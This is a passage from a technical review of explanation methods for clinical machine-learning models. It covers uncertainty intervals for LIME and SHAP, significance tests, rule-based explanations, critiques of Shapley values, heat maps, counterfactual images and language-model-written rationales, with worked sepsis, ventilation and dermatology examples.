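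A narrow interval is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, because running more copies shrinks the interval towards zero width without removing the misfit. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies, the uncertainty about φ disappears while the error term converges to the bias of the linear description. In the lactate and blood pressure example, equal weights gave 25 points per sign, and weights that halved with each removed sign gave 30. By the formula, 1,000 random copies would give 95% intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points and 29 to 31 points. These intervals don't overlap, although each correctly describes where its own regression will settle. The equal-weight sum also remains 7.5 percentage points off the model's output for every combination of signs, however many copies the analyst runs.

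The published check of the intervals has the same limit. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the "true" contribution, which was the same method's own estimate from 10,000 copies. Depending on the dataset, 91 to 97% of the BayesLIME intervals and 88 to 98% of the BayesSHAP intervals contained it. The intervals therefore predicted the result of a longer run fairly well on criminal-justice, credit and everyday image data.

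In a small user study, 31 people with a computer-science background tried to identify digits in images with each method's highest-ranked regions hidden. They were wrong 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME had chosen the regions and 25.7% when LIME had. BayesLIME's regions mattered slightly more to human readers, but this is evidence of how plausible its explanations are to people, not of what the network computed.

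### Choosing which copies to run

Every altered copy requires a run of the black box, so it helps to choose informative ones. Slack and colleagues' "focused sampling" generates a batch of candidates and favours those whose outputs the current fit predicts with the least certainty. On images of French bulldogs, it stabilised within a couple of hundred runs, while random sampling needed over 1,000.

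Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, argue that this rule can favour copies far from the patient. Their method, EAGLE, chooses the candidates with the highest values of

π(z) · zᵀVz

The second factor is large for input combinations about which the regression has little information, and the first keeps the chosen copy close to the patient. Chugh and colleagues prove that, for a Bayesian linear surrogate, the single next copy chosen by this rule is the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the contributions.

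Stability was measured by the overlap between the five top-ranked inputs in repeated runs, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Two lists that share four of their five inputs score 0.67. EAGLE averaged 0.78 to 0.86 on six datasets and LIME 0.65 to 0.77, although one rival method beat EAGLE on one tabular dataset and another beat it on one image dataset. EAGLE needed only 310 to 390 copies to shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500. It is still slower than plain LIME. On the COMPAS data, an explanation with 500 copies took about 8 seconds with EAGLE, 15 with BayesLIME and 0.1 with LIME.

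None of those six datasets is clinical. A workshop version, *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning*, included a diabetes dataset. On that dataset, the information-gain rule gave an average overlap of 0.63, so the leading inputs still changed noticeably between runs.

EAGLE also guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimated contributions lie within a chosen distance ν of the true ones. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to 1/ν², but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes about four times as many copies, while raising the confidence takes relatively few more. But the proof assumes that the black box's outputs are a linear sum plus random noise. The lactate and blood pressure model has no true linear contributions, so the probability 1 − δ applies to a simpler model than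 the one in use.

### Testing whether an input changes the output

Intervals describe the size of an input's contribution, while significance tests measure how surprising the model's output would be if the input made no difference (the null hypothesis). *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) adapted the conditional randomisation test, an established statistical procedure, to one patient's prediction.

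The analyst chooses an input j to test and a set C of other inputs to hold at the patient's values. The software fills in the remaining inputs at random, from their distribution among patients who match on the inputs it holds. The null hypothesis is that the model's outputs have the same distribution whether the software holds C alone or C together with j. The calculation has three steps:

1. Hold C and j at the patient's values, fill in the rest and record the output, t.
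2. Hold only C, fill in the rest (including j) and record the output. Repeat this K times.
3. Count how many of the K outputs are at least as high as t. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (K + 1).

Suppose 70% of patients with high lactate also have low blood pressure, and the analyst holds lactate fixed and tests blood pressure for the patient who has both signs. With both signs fixed, the output is always 60%. With only lactate fixed, about 69 of 99 random fillings produce low blood pressure and an output of 60%, and the rest give 20%. The p-value is about 0.70. Low blood pressure appears insignificant because most patients with high lactate have it, even though the output would drop by 40 points without it.

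The analyst may also compare averages of several outputs. If each recorded figure is the average of ten fillings, it can reach 60% without holding the blood pressure only if all ten readings are low, which has about a 3% chance. The p-value falls to about 0.04, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the test is valid with either choice, meaning that a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is false, and averaging makes that easier to detect. A small p-value is therefore evidence that an input has some effect, but not that the effect is large. A p-value of 0.04 also does not mean there is a 96% chance that blood pressure matters.

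The same paper connects these tests to Shapley values. When each comparison uses a single filling, a large positive effect guarantees a small expected p-value. This guarantee is weak, because it covers a test against every set at once, at the 5% level, only if the input's Shapley value is at least 0.975. In the lactate example, the whole rise above the baseline is 0.5, so no bar on the plot could reach that threshold. An input with a smaller Shapley value may still be significant, but the value alone cannot show it.

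Teneggi and colleagues tried the approach on microscope images of blood smears. Their network detected trophozoites, a growth stage of the malaria parasite, with over 99% accuracy on validation images. They divided each image into quarters so they could run all eight tests for each quarter. In an image with one infected cell, the quarter that contained it had a Shapley value near 1, and all eight p-values were close to zero. In another image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For each of these quarters, only the four tests in which the other infected quarter was hidden were significant, because a second infected cell added nothing to the network's output when one was already visible.

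These results illustrate the method but do not measure its error rates, and they did not meet the conditions of the proof. The p-values are valid only if the missing inputs are filled in with realistic values, drawn from their distribution given the other inputs. That distribution is as hard to estimate here as for conditional Shapley values. For the blood smears, the team filled the hidden quarters with the average of the training images, which does not look like a real smear.

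### Testing medical concepts by betting

A radiologist may care more about whether a model used the ragged edge of a lung nodule than about which pixels it used. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) extends the tests to concepts that users name in words. The software measures how much of a concept an image contains by comparing the network's internal representation of the image with a representation of the concept. The concept's representation can come from a model trained on images and text.

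A test of whether a concept matters to a model's output can use one of three null hypotheses. The first is that the output is unrelated to the concept across all images. The second is that the concept adds no information about the output once the other concepts are known. The third is that, for a single image, adding the concept to a chosen set of the image's observed concepts does not change the distribution of the output.

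Instead of computing a p-value, the software places a series of bets against the null hypothesis. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each round:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ · (1 + vₜκₜ)

where vₜ is the fraction of the wealth it stakes and κₜ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The software rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level when that happens. With half the wealth at stake and a steady payoff of 0.4, this takes 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.8 it takes nine. Concepts with a stronger link to the output thus tend to reach the threshold sooner, and their order gives a ranking.

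When users test many concepts, some will pass by chance, so Teneggi and Sulam include a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. Their real data were photographs of animals, birds and everyday objects. Anyone adapting the test for medicine would also have to show that the software's measure of "ragged edge" tracks ragged edges, because the test concerns that measure and not the radiologist's judgement.

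Other significance tests concern the disease rather than the model. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that an input adds no information about the true outcome beyond the other inputs. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) has the same aim for brain images, where neighbouring measurements are strongly correlated. Such tests can help researchers find markers of Alzheimer's disease, but a significant marker may have played no part in a particular patient's score.

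### Testing the region that a heat map highlights

Testing the region a heat map highlights is statistically difficult because the same image is used both to choose the region and to test it. If pure noise is divided into 100 independent patches and only the brightest is tested at the 5% level, that patch will appear significant more than 99% of the time. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with results from other images in which the procedure would have picked the same region.

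Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied the idea to brain scans. They defined the salient region as every pixel with a heat-map value above a set threshold, and compared it with the same region in a healthy person's scan. In the simpler of their two tests, the null hypothesis is that the average true signal in the region is the same in both images. The method assumes that each image is a fixed signal plus independent, normally distributed noise of known variance.

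To compute the p-value, the software varies the size of the difference between the two regions, keeps everything else in the images fixed, and finds the sizes for which the heat map would still select exactly the same region. The p-value is the probability, within that range, of a difference at least as large as the observed one. An exact calculation is possible because many image networks consist of piecewise linear operations, so the software can work out where the selected region changes.

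In simulated images of pure noise, the corrected test kept the false positive rate at the planned 5%, but the uncorrected test did not. The real data included 939 brain images with a tumour and 941 without. In one example without a tumour, the uncorrected p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one 0.78. In an example with a tumour, the corrected p-value was about 0.0002. Miwa and colleagues present the brain results as individual examples, which do not show how often the test is right across patients.

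*si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into general software. It can also test regions from programs that outline objects or flag anomalies, and can compare a region with its surroundings instead of with a healthy scan. In its examples from a public collection of brain-tumour scans, the uncorrected p-values are again small even for normal images, while the corrected ones are large.

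The null hypothesis in all of these tests concerns the brightness of pixels, not the output of the network. A low p-value means that the highlighted region looks different from the comparison, but it does not show that the network's diagnosis depended on that difference. A chest drain on an X-ray would pass easily because it is a real object that a healthy reference image lacks. A difference in anatomy or scanner settings between two people might also pass. The tests can identify a highlight that is only noise, but they can't distinguish a shortcut from a sign of disease.

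### Rules that hold with a stated probability

Another kind of explanation is a rule that gives a condition that is enough for the prediction, usually with some exceptions. Anchors, which the team behind LIME introduced in 2018, produces such rules. Suppose the lactate and blood pressure model triggers an alarm when the estimated risk reaches 50%, which happens only in patients with both high lactate and low blood pressure. If 70% of patients with high lactate also have low blood pressure, the rule "high lactate, therefore alarm" holds with probability 0.7. Adding "low blood pressure" to the condition raises the probability to 1.

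*MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method, sets out the definitions. The precision of a rule is the share of altered copies satisfying the rule for which the model makes the same prediction as for the patient. Its coverage is the size of the group to which the rule applies. Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet

P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

This formula contains two probabilities. The threshold τ limits how many exceptions the rule may have, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the rule meets that threshold, given that the software has tried only a sample of copies. If the alarm sounds for 70 of 100 copies with high lactate, the true precision could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.8. Trying more copies would narrow this range but would not make the rule more precise.

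Precision also depends on how the software creates the copies. If it drew blood pressures from all patients instead of those with high lactate, and 40% of all patients had low pressure, the same rule would have a precision of 0.4. Doctors may also know "precision" as the share of alarms that are correct. That is a different quantity, because a rule can have a precision of 1 even if most of the alarms it describes are false.

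*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to judge whether a few known inputs are enough to explain a decision. One is the probability that the decision stays the same, which is 0.7 for high lactate. The other is the expected prediction, which averages the risk over the unknown inputs and here equals 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. When only high lactate is known, the average risk is therefore just below the alarm threshold, even though the alarm sounds for most such patients.

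Rules that have exceptions can contradict each other. In the same example, "normal blood pressure, therefore no alarm" always holds. A patient with high lactate and normal pressure meets the conditions of both this rule and the high-lactate rule, which give opposite answers. Two rules without exceptions could not conflict like this, because the model gives each patient only one prediction. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original Anchors experiments on income, reoffending and loan data and found such conflicts in every dataset and model.

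*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives another theoretical reason to prefer rules without exceptions. If the model could be a decision tree of unlimited size, a rule with precision below 1 places no useful limit on its predictions for any finite group of patients. The tree could isolate each of them in a tiny branch, predict anything there, and follow the rule everywhere else. The rule becomes informative if its precision is exactly 1 or if the tree's size is limited.

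### Why the shortest rule is hard to find

A list of all the patient's values is always a perfect rule, so an explanation of this kind is only useful if it is short. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) gives a formal definition for models with yes/no inputs and outputs. A set of inputs S is δ-relevant if

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

where Φ is the model, x is the patient and y is a random case in which every input outside S is equally likely to be yes or no. The task is to find the smallest such set.

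In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved that it is generally infeasible even to decide whether any set of at most k inputs preserves the prediction with a required probability. The problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines searching through the possible sets with counting the cases in which each set preserves the prediction. A model with 97 yes/no inputs has about 64 million sets of five, and each leaves 2⁹² ways to fill in the remaining inputs.

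Sampling makes the counting easier if the user accepts a gap between clear successes and clear failures, but the search for the smallest set remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that no fast method can guarantee a reasonable approximation to that set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the worst case, a fast method may return a very long rule where a short one exists. The proofs cover all possible yes/no models, so the problem may be much easier for a particular clinical model.

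Decision trees are a partial exception. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that counting is no longer difficult for a single tree, though the search may still be hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that software can quickly find a set of features from which none can be dropped without making the prediction uncertain. Finding the smallest such set has no fast general solution unless P = NP.

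Anchors avoids the problem by building rules one condition at a time and keeping the most promising candidates. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that this gives no guarantee on length, because the rule grows until it meets the precision threshold. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) offers guarantees on both precision and length and uses a constraint solver for the difficult search, though the computation can still be slow.

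### When Shapley values and rules disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also use rules to criticise SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one set of inputs that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any input were removed. They show that Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant inputs and zero for relevant ones.

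For example, an invented model gives every ventilated patient a risk of 50%. For patients who are not ventilated, the risk is 60% with rapid breathing and 20% without. The four combinations of ventilation and breathing rate are equally common, so the average risk is 45%. For a patient who is ventilated and breathing rapidly, ventilation alone guarantees the output of 50%, and the breathing rate is irrelevant.

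The Shapley values show the opposite. Adding ventilation first raises the expected output from 45% to 50%, and adding rapid breathing then changes nothing. Adding rapid breathing first raises it from 45% to 55%, and adding ventilation then lowers it to 50%. Ventilation's average contribution is therefore (5 − 5)/2 = 0 points, and rapid breathing's is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 points. The plot would show rapid breathing as the only reason for the risk, even though the risk does not depend on it.

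Later papers from the same line of work strengthened the case. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings exist for yes/no functions with any number of inputs. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example in which the irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value, ignoring sign. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the problem in practical decision trees, but leaves the study of fixed-baseline Shapley values to future work. A fixed baseline doesn't help in the ventilation example. If the baseline is a patient who is neither ventilated nor breathing rapidly, ventilation gets 10 points and rapid breathing gets 20.

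One can defend the Shapley value on the ground that it measures something other than relevance. Someone who knew only that the patient was breathing rapidly would be right to raise the expected output from 45% to 55%, and the Shapley value includes that step in its average. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) notes that relevance may itself be too weak a concept to rank inputs, because many can be relevant to one prediction.

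The critics propose changing what the calculation averages. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the trouble comes from including sets of inputs that should not count. In the ventilation example, a set could score 1 if it guarantees the patient's output and 0 otherwise. Ventilation would then get all the credit, but the result would no longer be in percentage points of risk. *The Explanation Game* (2025) presents redefined SHAP scores meant to remove the reported flaws, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists alternatives from other groups, including measures of voting power. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still argue that existing Shapley-based explanations can mislead decision-makers, and by July 2026 Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, was presenting a successor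 called nuSHAP. Speed may be an obstacle, since Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any version that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast algorithm, even for some simple classes of model.

The mathematics of the critique is sound, and the ventilation example needs only two inputs. A SHAP bar therefore does not prove that a patient's output depends on that input. The proofs do not show how often clinical models produce such reversals. A user who suspects one can change the input and rerun the model. In the example, changing the breathing input to normal would leave the risk at 50%.

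### Importance across equally accurate models

All the methods so far explain one fixed model, but other models may predict about as well for different reasons. The Shapley variable importance cloud (ShapleyVIC) measures how much an input's importance varies among these models. It describes whole models and does not explain individual predictions.

The method first fits the best model of a chosen type, then samples others that are nearly as good. *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (2022) gives a typical limit of 5% above the minimum loss, the measure of prediction error. For each model, the software calculates a Shapley-based measure of how much the model relies on each input. It then pools the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ.

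*Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) applied this to MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. Across 350 nearly optimal logistic regression models, the ranking of inputs differed from the SHAP ranking for the best model. Creatinine ranked among the top seven inputs in 19 of the models. A researcher who looked only at the best model could easily miss that some nearly optimal models rely heavily on creatinine.

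*A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* (2022) also used the method to choose inputs for a score that predicts early death or unplanned readmission. For each input, the system reports a 95% prediction interval, which is the range where the input's importance would probably fall in a new, nearly optimal model. This differs from a confidence interval for the average importance. Suppose an input's importance averages 2 units over 350 models, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about 1.8 to 2.2, while the prediction interval for the next model is about −1 to 5. Sampling more models would narrow the confidence interval but leave the prediction interval almost unchanged.

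The interval applies only to the kind of model the researchers sampled. In the MIMIC study these were logistic regressions, so gradient-boosted trees with the same accuracy could rely on creatinine more or less than that range indicates. The researchers also chose the 5% limit, and a looser one would admit more models and usually widen the interval.

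## Heat maps, altered images, similar cases and written rationales

Unlike a creatinine result, a single pixel of an X-ray means nothing on its own, so explanations of image models use regions of the image, altered versions of it or other images that resemble it. Many newer systems also give a written explanation.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the heat-map method that dominates clinical imaging papers. Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, it needs access to the inside of the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, or channels, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most complex but still have a position in the image. The calculation has four steps:

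1. Choose an output, such as the pneumonia score y, and calculate its gradient for every cell of every channel. The gradient is the rate at which y changes when the value in that cell increases slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each channel k. The result, αₖ, is the channel's weight.
3. In each cell, multiply the value of every channel, Aₖ, by its weight, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).
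4. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, and colour it.

Suppose a network has only two channels. One responds to cloudy patches and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to sharp edges and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright on the map. A cell with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the software replaces with zero, so the map leaves out evidence against pneumonia.

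The result is approximate, partly because gradients describe the effect of small changes and may not predict what would happen if the cloudy patch disappeared. Averaging the gradients also gives each channel the same weight everywhere, even if the network treats a pattern differently at the top and bottom of the lung.

The map is coarse because the network's last layer is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, or about 2.5 cm of a chest 35 cm across, which is larger than many lung nodules. Interpolation smooths the colours on the screen but adds no detail. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) cites a more extreme case, a brain-scan network whose last layer had only 3 × 3 × 3 cells, so that each cell covered 64,000 points of the 120 × 120 × 120 scan.

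Even a sharp map would show only where the evidence was, because step 3 adds all the channels together and loses track of which pattern contributed. A bright area on the map over the lung could come from an opacity, a tube lying across the lung or the general brightness of the film. The problem is worse for skin lesions, where colour, border and pigment pattern all occupy the same place. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes this as a general limit of methods that highlight regions.

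Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, including a word in a written answer. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a radiology model that drafts reports and answers questions. The heat map changes with the question, so asking about a fracture produces a different map from asking about the heart. The model is not cleared for clinical use.

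### Covering parts of the input

Occlusion is a more direct test. The software covers one patch of the image, reruns the model, records how far the score falls, and repeats this for every patch. But if a film shows two opacities and either is enough for a pneumonia label, covering one of them barely changes the score, as with the two infected cells in the blood smear. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave maps similar to those from occlusion with far less computing.

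A lung image with a black square in it is also as unrealistic as the impossible patients that filling in values independently can create. Blake and colleagues warn that this lack of realism may matter more in medicine than in everyday photography. Brain scans all look much alike, so a network trained on them may react strongly to anything unusual.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) developed ReX, a tool that looks for a small region of an image that is enough for the classifier's output, in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) defines a region as a sufficient explanation if the classifier gives the same label when everything outside the region is covered, and if no smaller part of the region would be enough.

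To find one, ReX divides the image into four parts and tests every combination of covered and uncovered parts. It gives each part a "responsibility" score, which is higher when fewer other parts have to stay visible with it. ReX then subdivides the parts in the combinations that keep the label and repeats the test. It repeats the whole process from several random starting divisions and ranks the pixels by responsibility, from highest to lowest. Finally, it uncovers pixels in that order until the model gives the original label again. Like Anchors, this shortcut does not guarantee the smallest result.

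A sufficient region also doesn't guarantee the label in every image that contains it. The label stays the same when the rest of the image is black, but it might change if the rest came from another patient's scan. Kelly and colleagues therefore also use "complete" explanations, which must be sufficient and must also change the label when they alone are covered. In the film with two opacities, either opacity is a sufficient explanation, and the complete explanation contains both.

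The developers call these explanations causal, meaning that the region causes the model's output, not the disease. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a brain scan with a tumour in which the classifier correctly reported cancer, but the region that ReX found was the patient's eyeball.

Blake and colleagues compared ReX with four other methods on about 1,250 brain-scan slices that a classifier had correctly labelled as showing a tumour. They measured how closely the region each method highlighted overlapped with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, where 1 is a perfect match. ReX averaged 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.33, SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE, which uses random masks, 0.10. ReX also highlighted one or two separate areas per scan, while Grad-CAM highlighted about nine and SHAP twelve. The team included ReX's developers and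 left most settings at their defaults. More importantly, overlap with a radiologist's outline measures whether an explanation is plausible to an expert, not whether it is faithful to how the classifier reached its answer.

*From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) reports that, in text models that look for signs of depression in social media posts, LIME has picked out words such as "hopeless" and "alone". As with images, the highlighting doesn't show what the marked parts mean in context. "Alone" could come from "I feel so alone" or "finally some time alone". LIME also tests words by deleting them, which leaves broken sentences that the model may handle unpredictably.

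### Counterfactual images and the dermatology audit

A counterfactual image is a version of the scan altered so that the classifier gives a different answer. It can show differences in texture or colour that a heat map cannot, and Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, argue that such differences often carry the relevant information in medical images. Researchers usually make these images by training a generative model, a second network that produces images, to alter scans until the classifier changes its answer. A person then has to identify what changed between the original scan and the altered one.

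DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed use of this method in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. They audited five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. Two were academic models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and the fifth imitated the winner of a machine-learning competition. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the audit at length.

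Each generator learned from three requirements:

- The altered image must look real to another network trained to spot generated images.
- The classifier's output for it must fall in a chosen band, such as 0.8 to 0.9.
- Running the altered image through the generator again, with the original output as the target, must approximately restore the original image. This discourages unnecessary changes.

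The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. One collection contained dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and the other contained ordinary clinical photographs. The generator made two versions of each original, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. After removing pairs with visible artefacts or the wrong output, the team kept 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals. Two dermatologists recorded every difference they saw between the versions, without knowing which was which. They first used their own words, then chose mostly from a list compiled from those descriptions.

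The most frequent difference was the darkness of the lesion, which they noted in most pairs. Darker pigment made nearly all the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, both recognised signs of melanoma.

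Other differences were outside the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin was usually associated with a benign classification in dermoscopic images, but could be associated with a malignant one in clinical photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might learn to link hair with malignancy if many melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin. The texture and pinkness of the background also mattered. For one classifier, the dermatologists recorded a pinker background in 42% of dermoscopic pairs.

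DeGrave and colleagues checked the pinkness finding without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 real images and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The average score moved by at most 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that colour balance affects these classifiers, and a clinic could change the colour balance of its images by using a different lamp. No comparable method existed for adding or removing a pigment network alone, so most of the other findings depend on the generated images.

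### How the generator can mislead

A generator can make changes that don't affect the classifier's prediction. In an earlier version of the technique, the network that scored realism compared altered images only with real images that had received the same prediction. If malignant images often contained a ruler, the generator might add one even though the classifier ignored it. DeGrave and colleagues compared altered images with real images of every kind instead, so the generator was no longer rewarded for adding a ruler. Comparing the benign version with the malignant one, rather than with the original, also cancels out changes that the generator makes to every image.

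The malignant versions often had darker background skin, especially for the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have blended skin tone with lighting and camera exposure, so the audit could not identify which of them the classifier used. How often a difference appeared also depended on what the generator could draw well and what the dermatologists could see. The size of the changes was partly a choice, because the team reduced the weight on restoring the original image from the previously suggested 100 to 3 so that people could see the differences.

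Kelly and colleagues found signs of a more serious failure when they trained the GANterfactual method on brain scans and skin lesions with its default settings. The altered images were much more alike than the originals, so the generator had probably learned to make roughly the same change to every patient's image. Realistic images can still have this problem. Eye specialists could hardly tell the altered retinal scans in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* from real ones. This realism makes the images easier to interpret, but it does not show that the classifier responded to the features a specialist would notice.

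Kelly and colleagues propose altering images without a generator. For a scan labelled healthy, their software finds the closest scan labelled diseased and looks up the region that ReX identified as sufficient for that label. It then moves the pixel values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards those in that region, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the label changes. With complete explanations, it changed the labels of 85% of 560 brain scans within a tight limit on visible change, and 67% of 277 skin images within a looser one.

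Every change can be traced to a real scan, but a patch that flips the label may not resemble disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not simulate a tumour. However, tiny, meaningless changes can flip the output of many image networks, so such a patch shows that the classifier can be flipped in this way but not what it relies on in ordinary scans.

### Similar cases

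Doctors often reason by comparing a patient with earlier ones, and software can imitate this by showing similar cases from the training data. *MiMICRI*, a paper on heart imaging, describes some systems that show a whole similar case and others that show typical image patches resembling parts of the patient's scan.

Software that retrieves similar cases normally compares the network's internal descriptions of the images. Each description is a list of several hundred or more numbers taken from one of the network's last layers. The software calculates this list for every stored case and retrieves the cases whose numbers are closest to the patient's. The numbers rarely have names, but suppose that one measures the visible edge of a collapsed lung and another measures a chest drain. The patient scores 0.2 and 0.9. A stored case with 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.1 away, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 is about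 1.1 away. The software shows the first case because both patients have a drain, but a radiologist who sees two films of pneumothorax may assume that the software matched them on the collapsed lung.

Comparing the pixels directly avoids this hidden description, but two films of the same chest can differ at nearly every pixel if the patient moved slightly. Kelly and colleagues nevertheless used pixel distance to find the closest scan. A learned measure would have matched human judgements of similarity better but would have added another black box.

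A retrieved case may also have played no part in the prediction. Training on the cases set the network's weights, but the network does not look the cases up when it processes a new film. Some models do compute their predictions by comparing the input with stored prototypes. Kandala and colleagues describe one such approach, ProtoDep, which compares a person's posts with representative examples of depressive behaviour. Even then, the user has to guess which shared feature mattered. If four of five retrieved cases had the disease, the patient's risk is not necessarily 80%, because the proportion depends on how many diseased cases the collection contains.

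### Written rationales

A language model can produce a fluent explanation in several ways, and they differ in what information it has about the prediction.

| How the text arises | What the language model receives | Its link to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It explains its own answer | The image or record, and the text written so far | The same network produces both, but the text is not a record of the computation |
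| It justifies another model's answer | The image or record, and that model's answer | Only the answer itself |
| It rewrites a feature attribution | The prediction and a list of SHAP or LIME contributions | As close as the attribution is |

When a model explains its own answer, it writes one piece of text at a time, basing each on the input and on what it has already written. The written reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it comes before the answer. Basu (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tests for this influence by editing details in the reasoning, such as left or right, and checking whether the answer changes to match. The text can also have little connection to the scan. For mammography models, *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that answers, confidence and explanations were all largely independent of the image.

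Alili, McKane and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, use one model to justify another's decisions. A classifier reads radiology reports and decides whether a patient with cancer in the bones needs an orthopaedic referral. The researchers then give a general language model, Llama 3.1, the report and the decision, but none of the classifier's internal values. If the decision was "no referral", they prompt Llama for findings that support not referring the patient. They prompt it for supporting findings even when the decision is wrong, and a long report will usually contain some. They state that they wanted rationales that match clinicians' reasoning and did not intend to explain the classifier's internal workings.

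Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, have a language model make its own diabetes prediction using medical reference texts. As a safeguard, the system shows the language model's explanation only if its prediction matches the main model's, though two models can agree for different reasons. The main model was right in 75% of test cases, the language model in 71%, and they agreed in 82%. These figures imply that both were right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 18%. About 22% of the explanations shown would therefore support a wrong prediction, compared with an error rate of 25% for the main model alone.

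A language model has more relevant information to work with when its task is to rewrite SHAP values as text. In the heart-rhythm system described in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, the prompt contains the predicted label, the confidence, the baseline and the inputs with the largest contributions, each with its measured value, its SHAP value and a plus or minus sign. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) adds statistics about the whole patient group, so that the text can put a patient's risk of returning to the emergency department in context.

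A written rationale that a language model generates from SHAP values has all the weaknesses of those values and can add errors of its own. For example, if the SHAP values show that high lactate and low blood pressure each add 25 points, the language model could write "Poor circulation is raising the patient's risk of death", a medical explanation that the risk model may not contain. To limit such additions, *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* gives the language model only probabilities and SHAP contributions, and instructs it not to make causal claims or new diagnoses.

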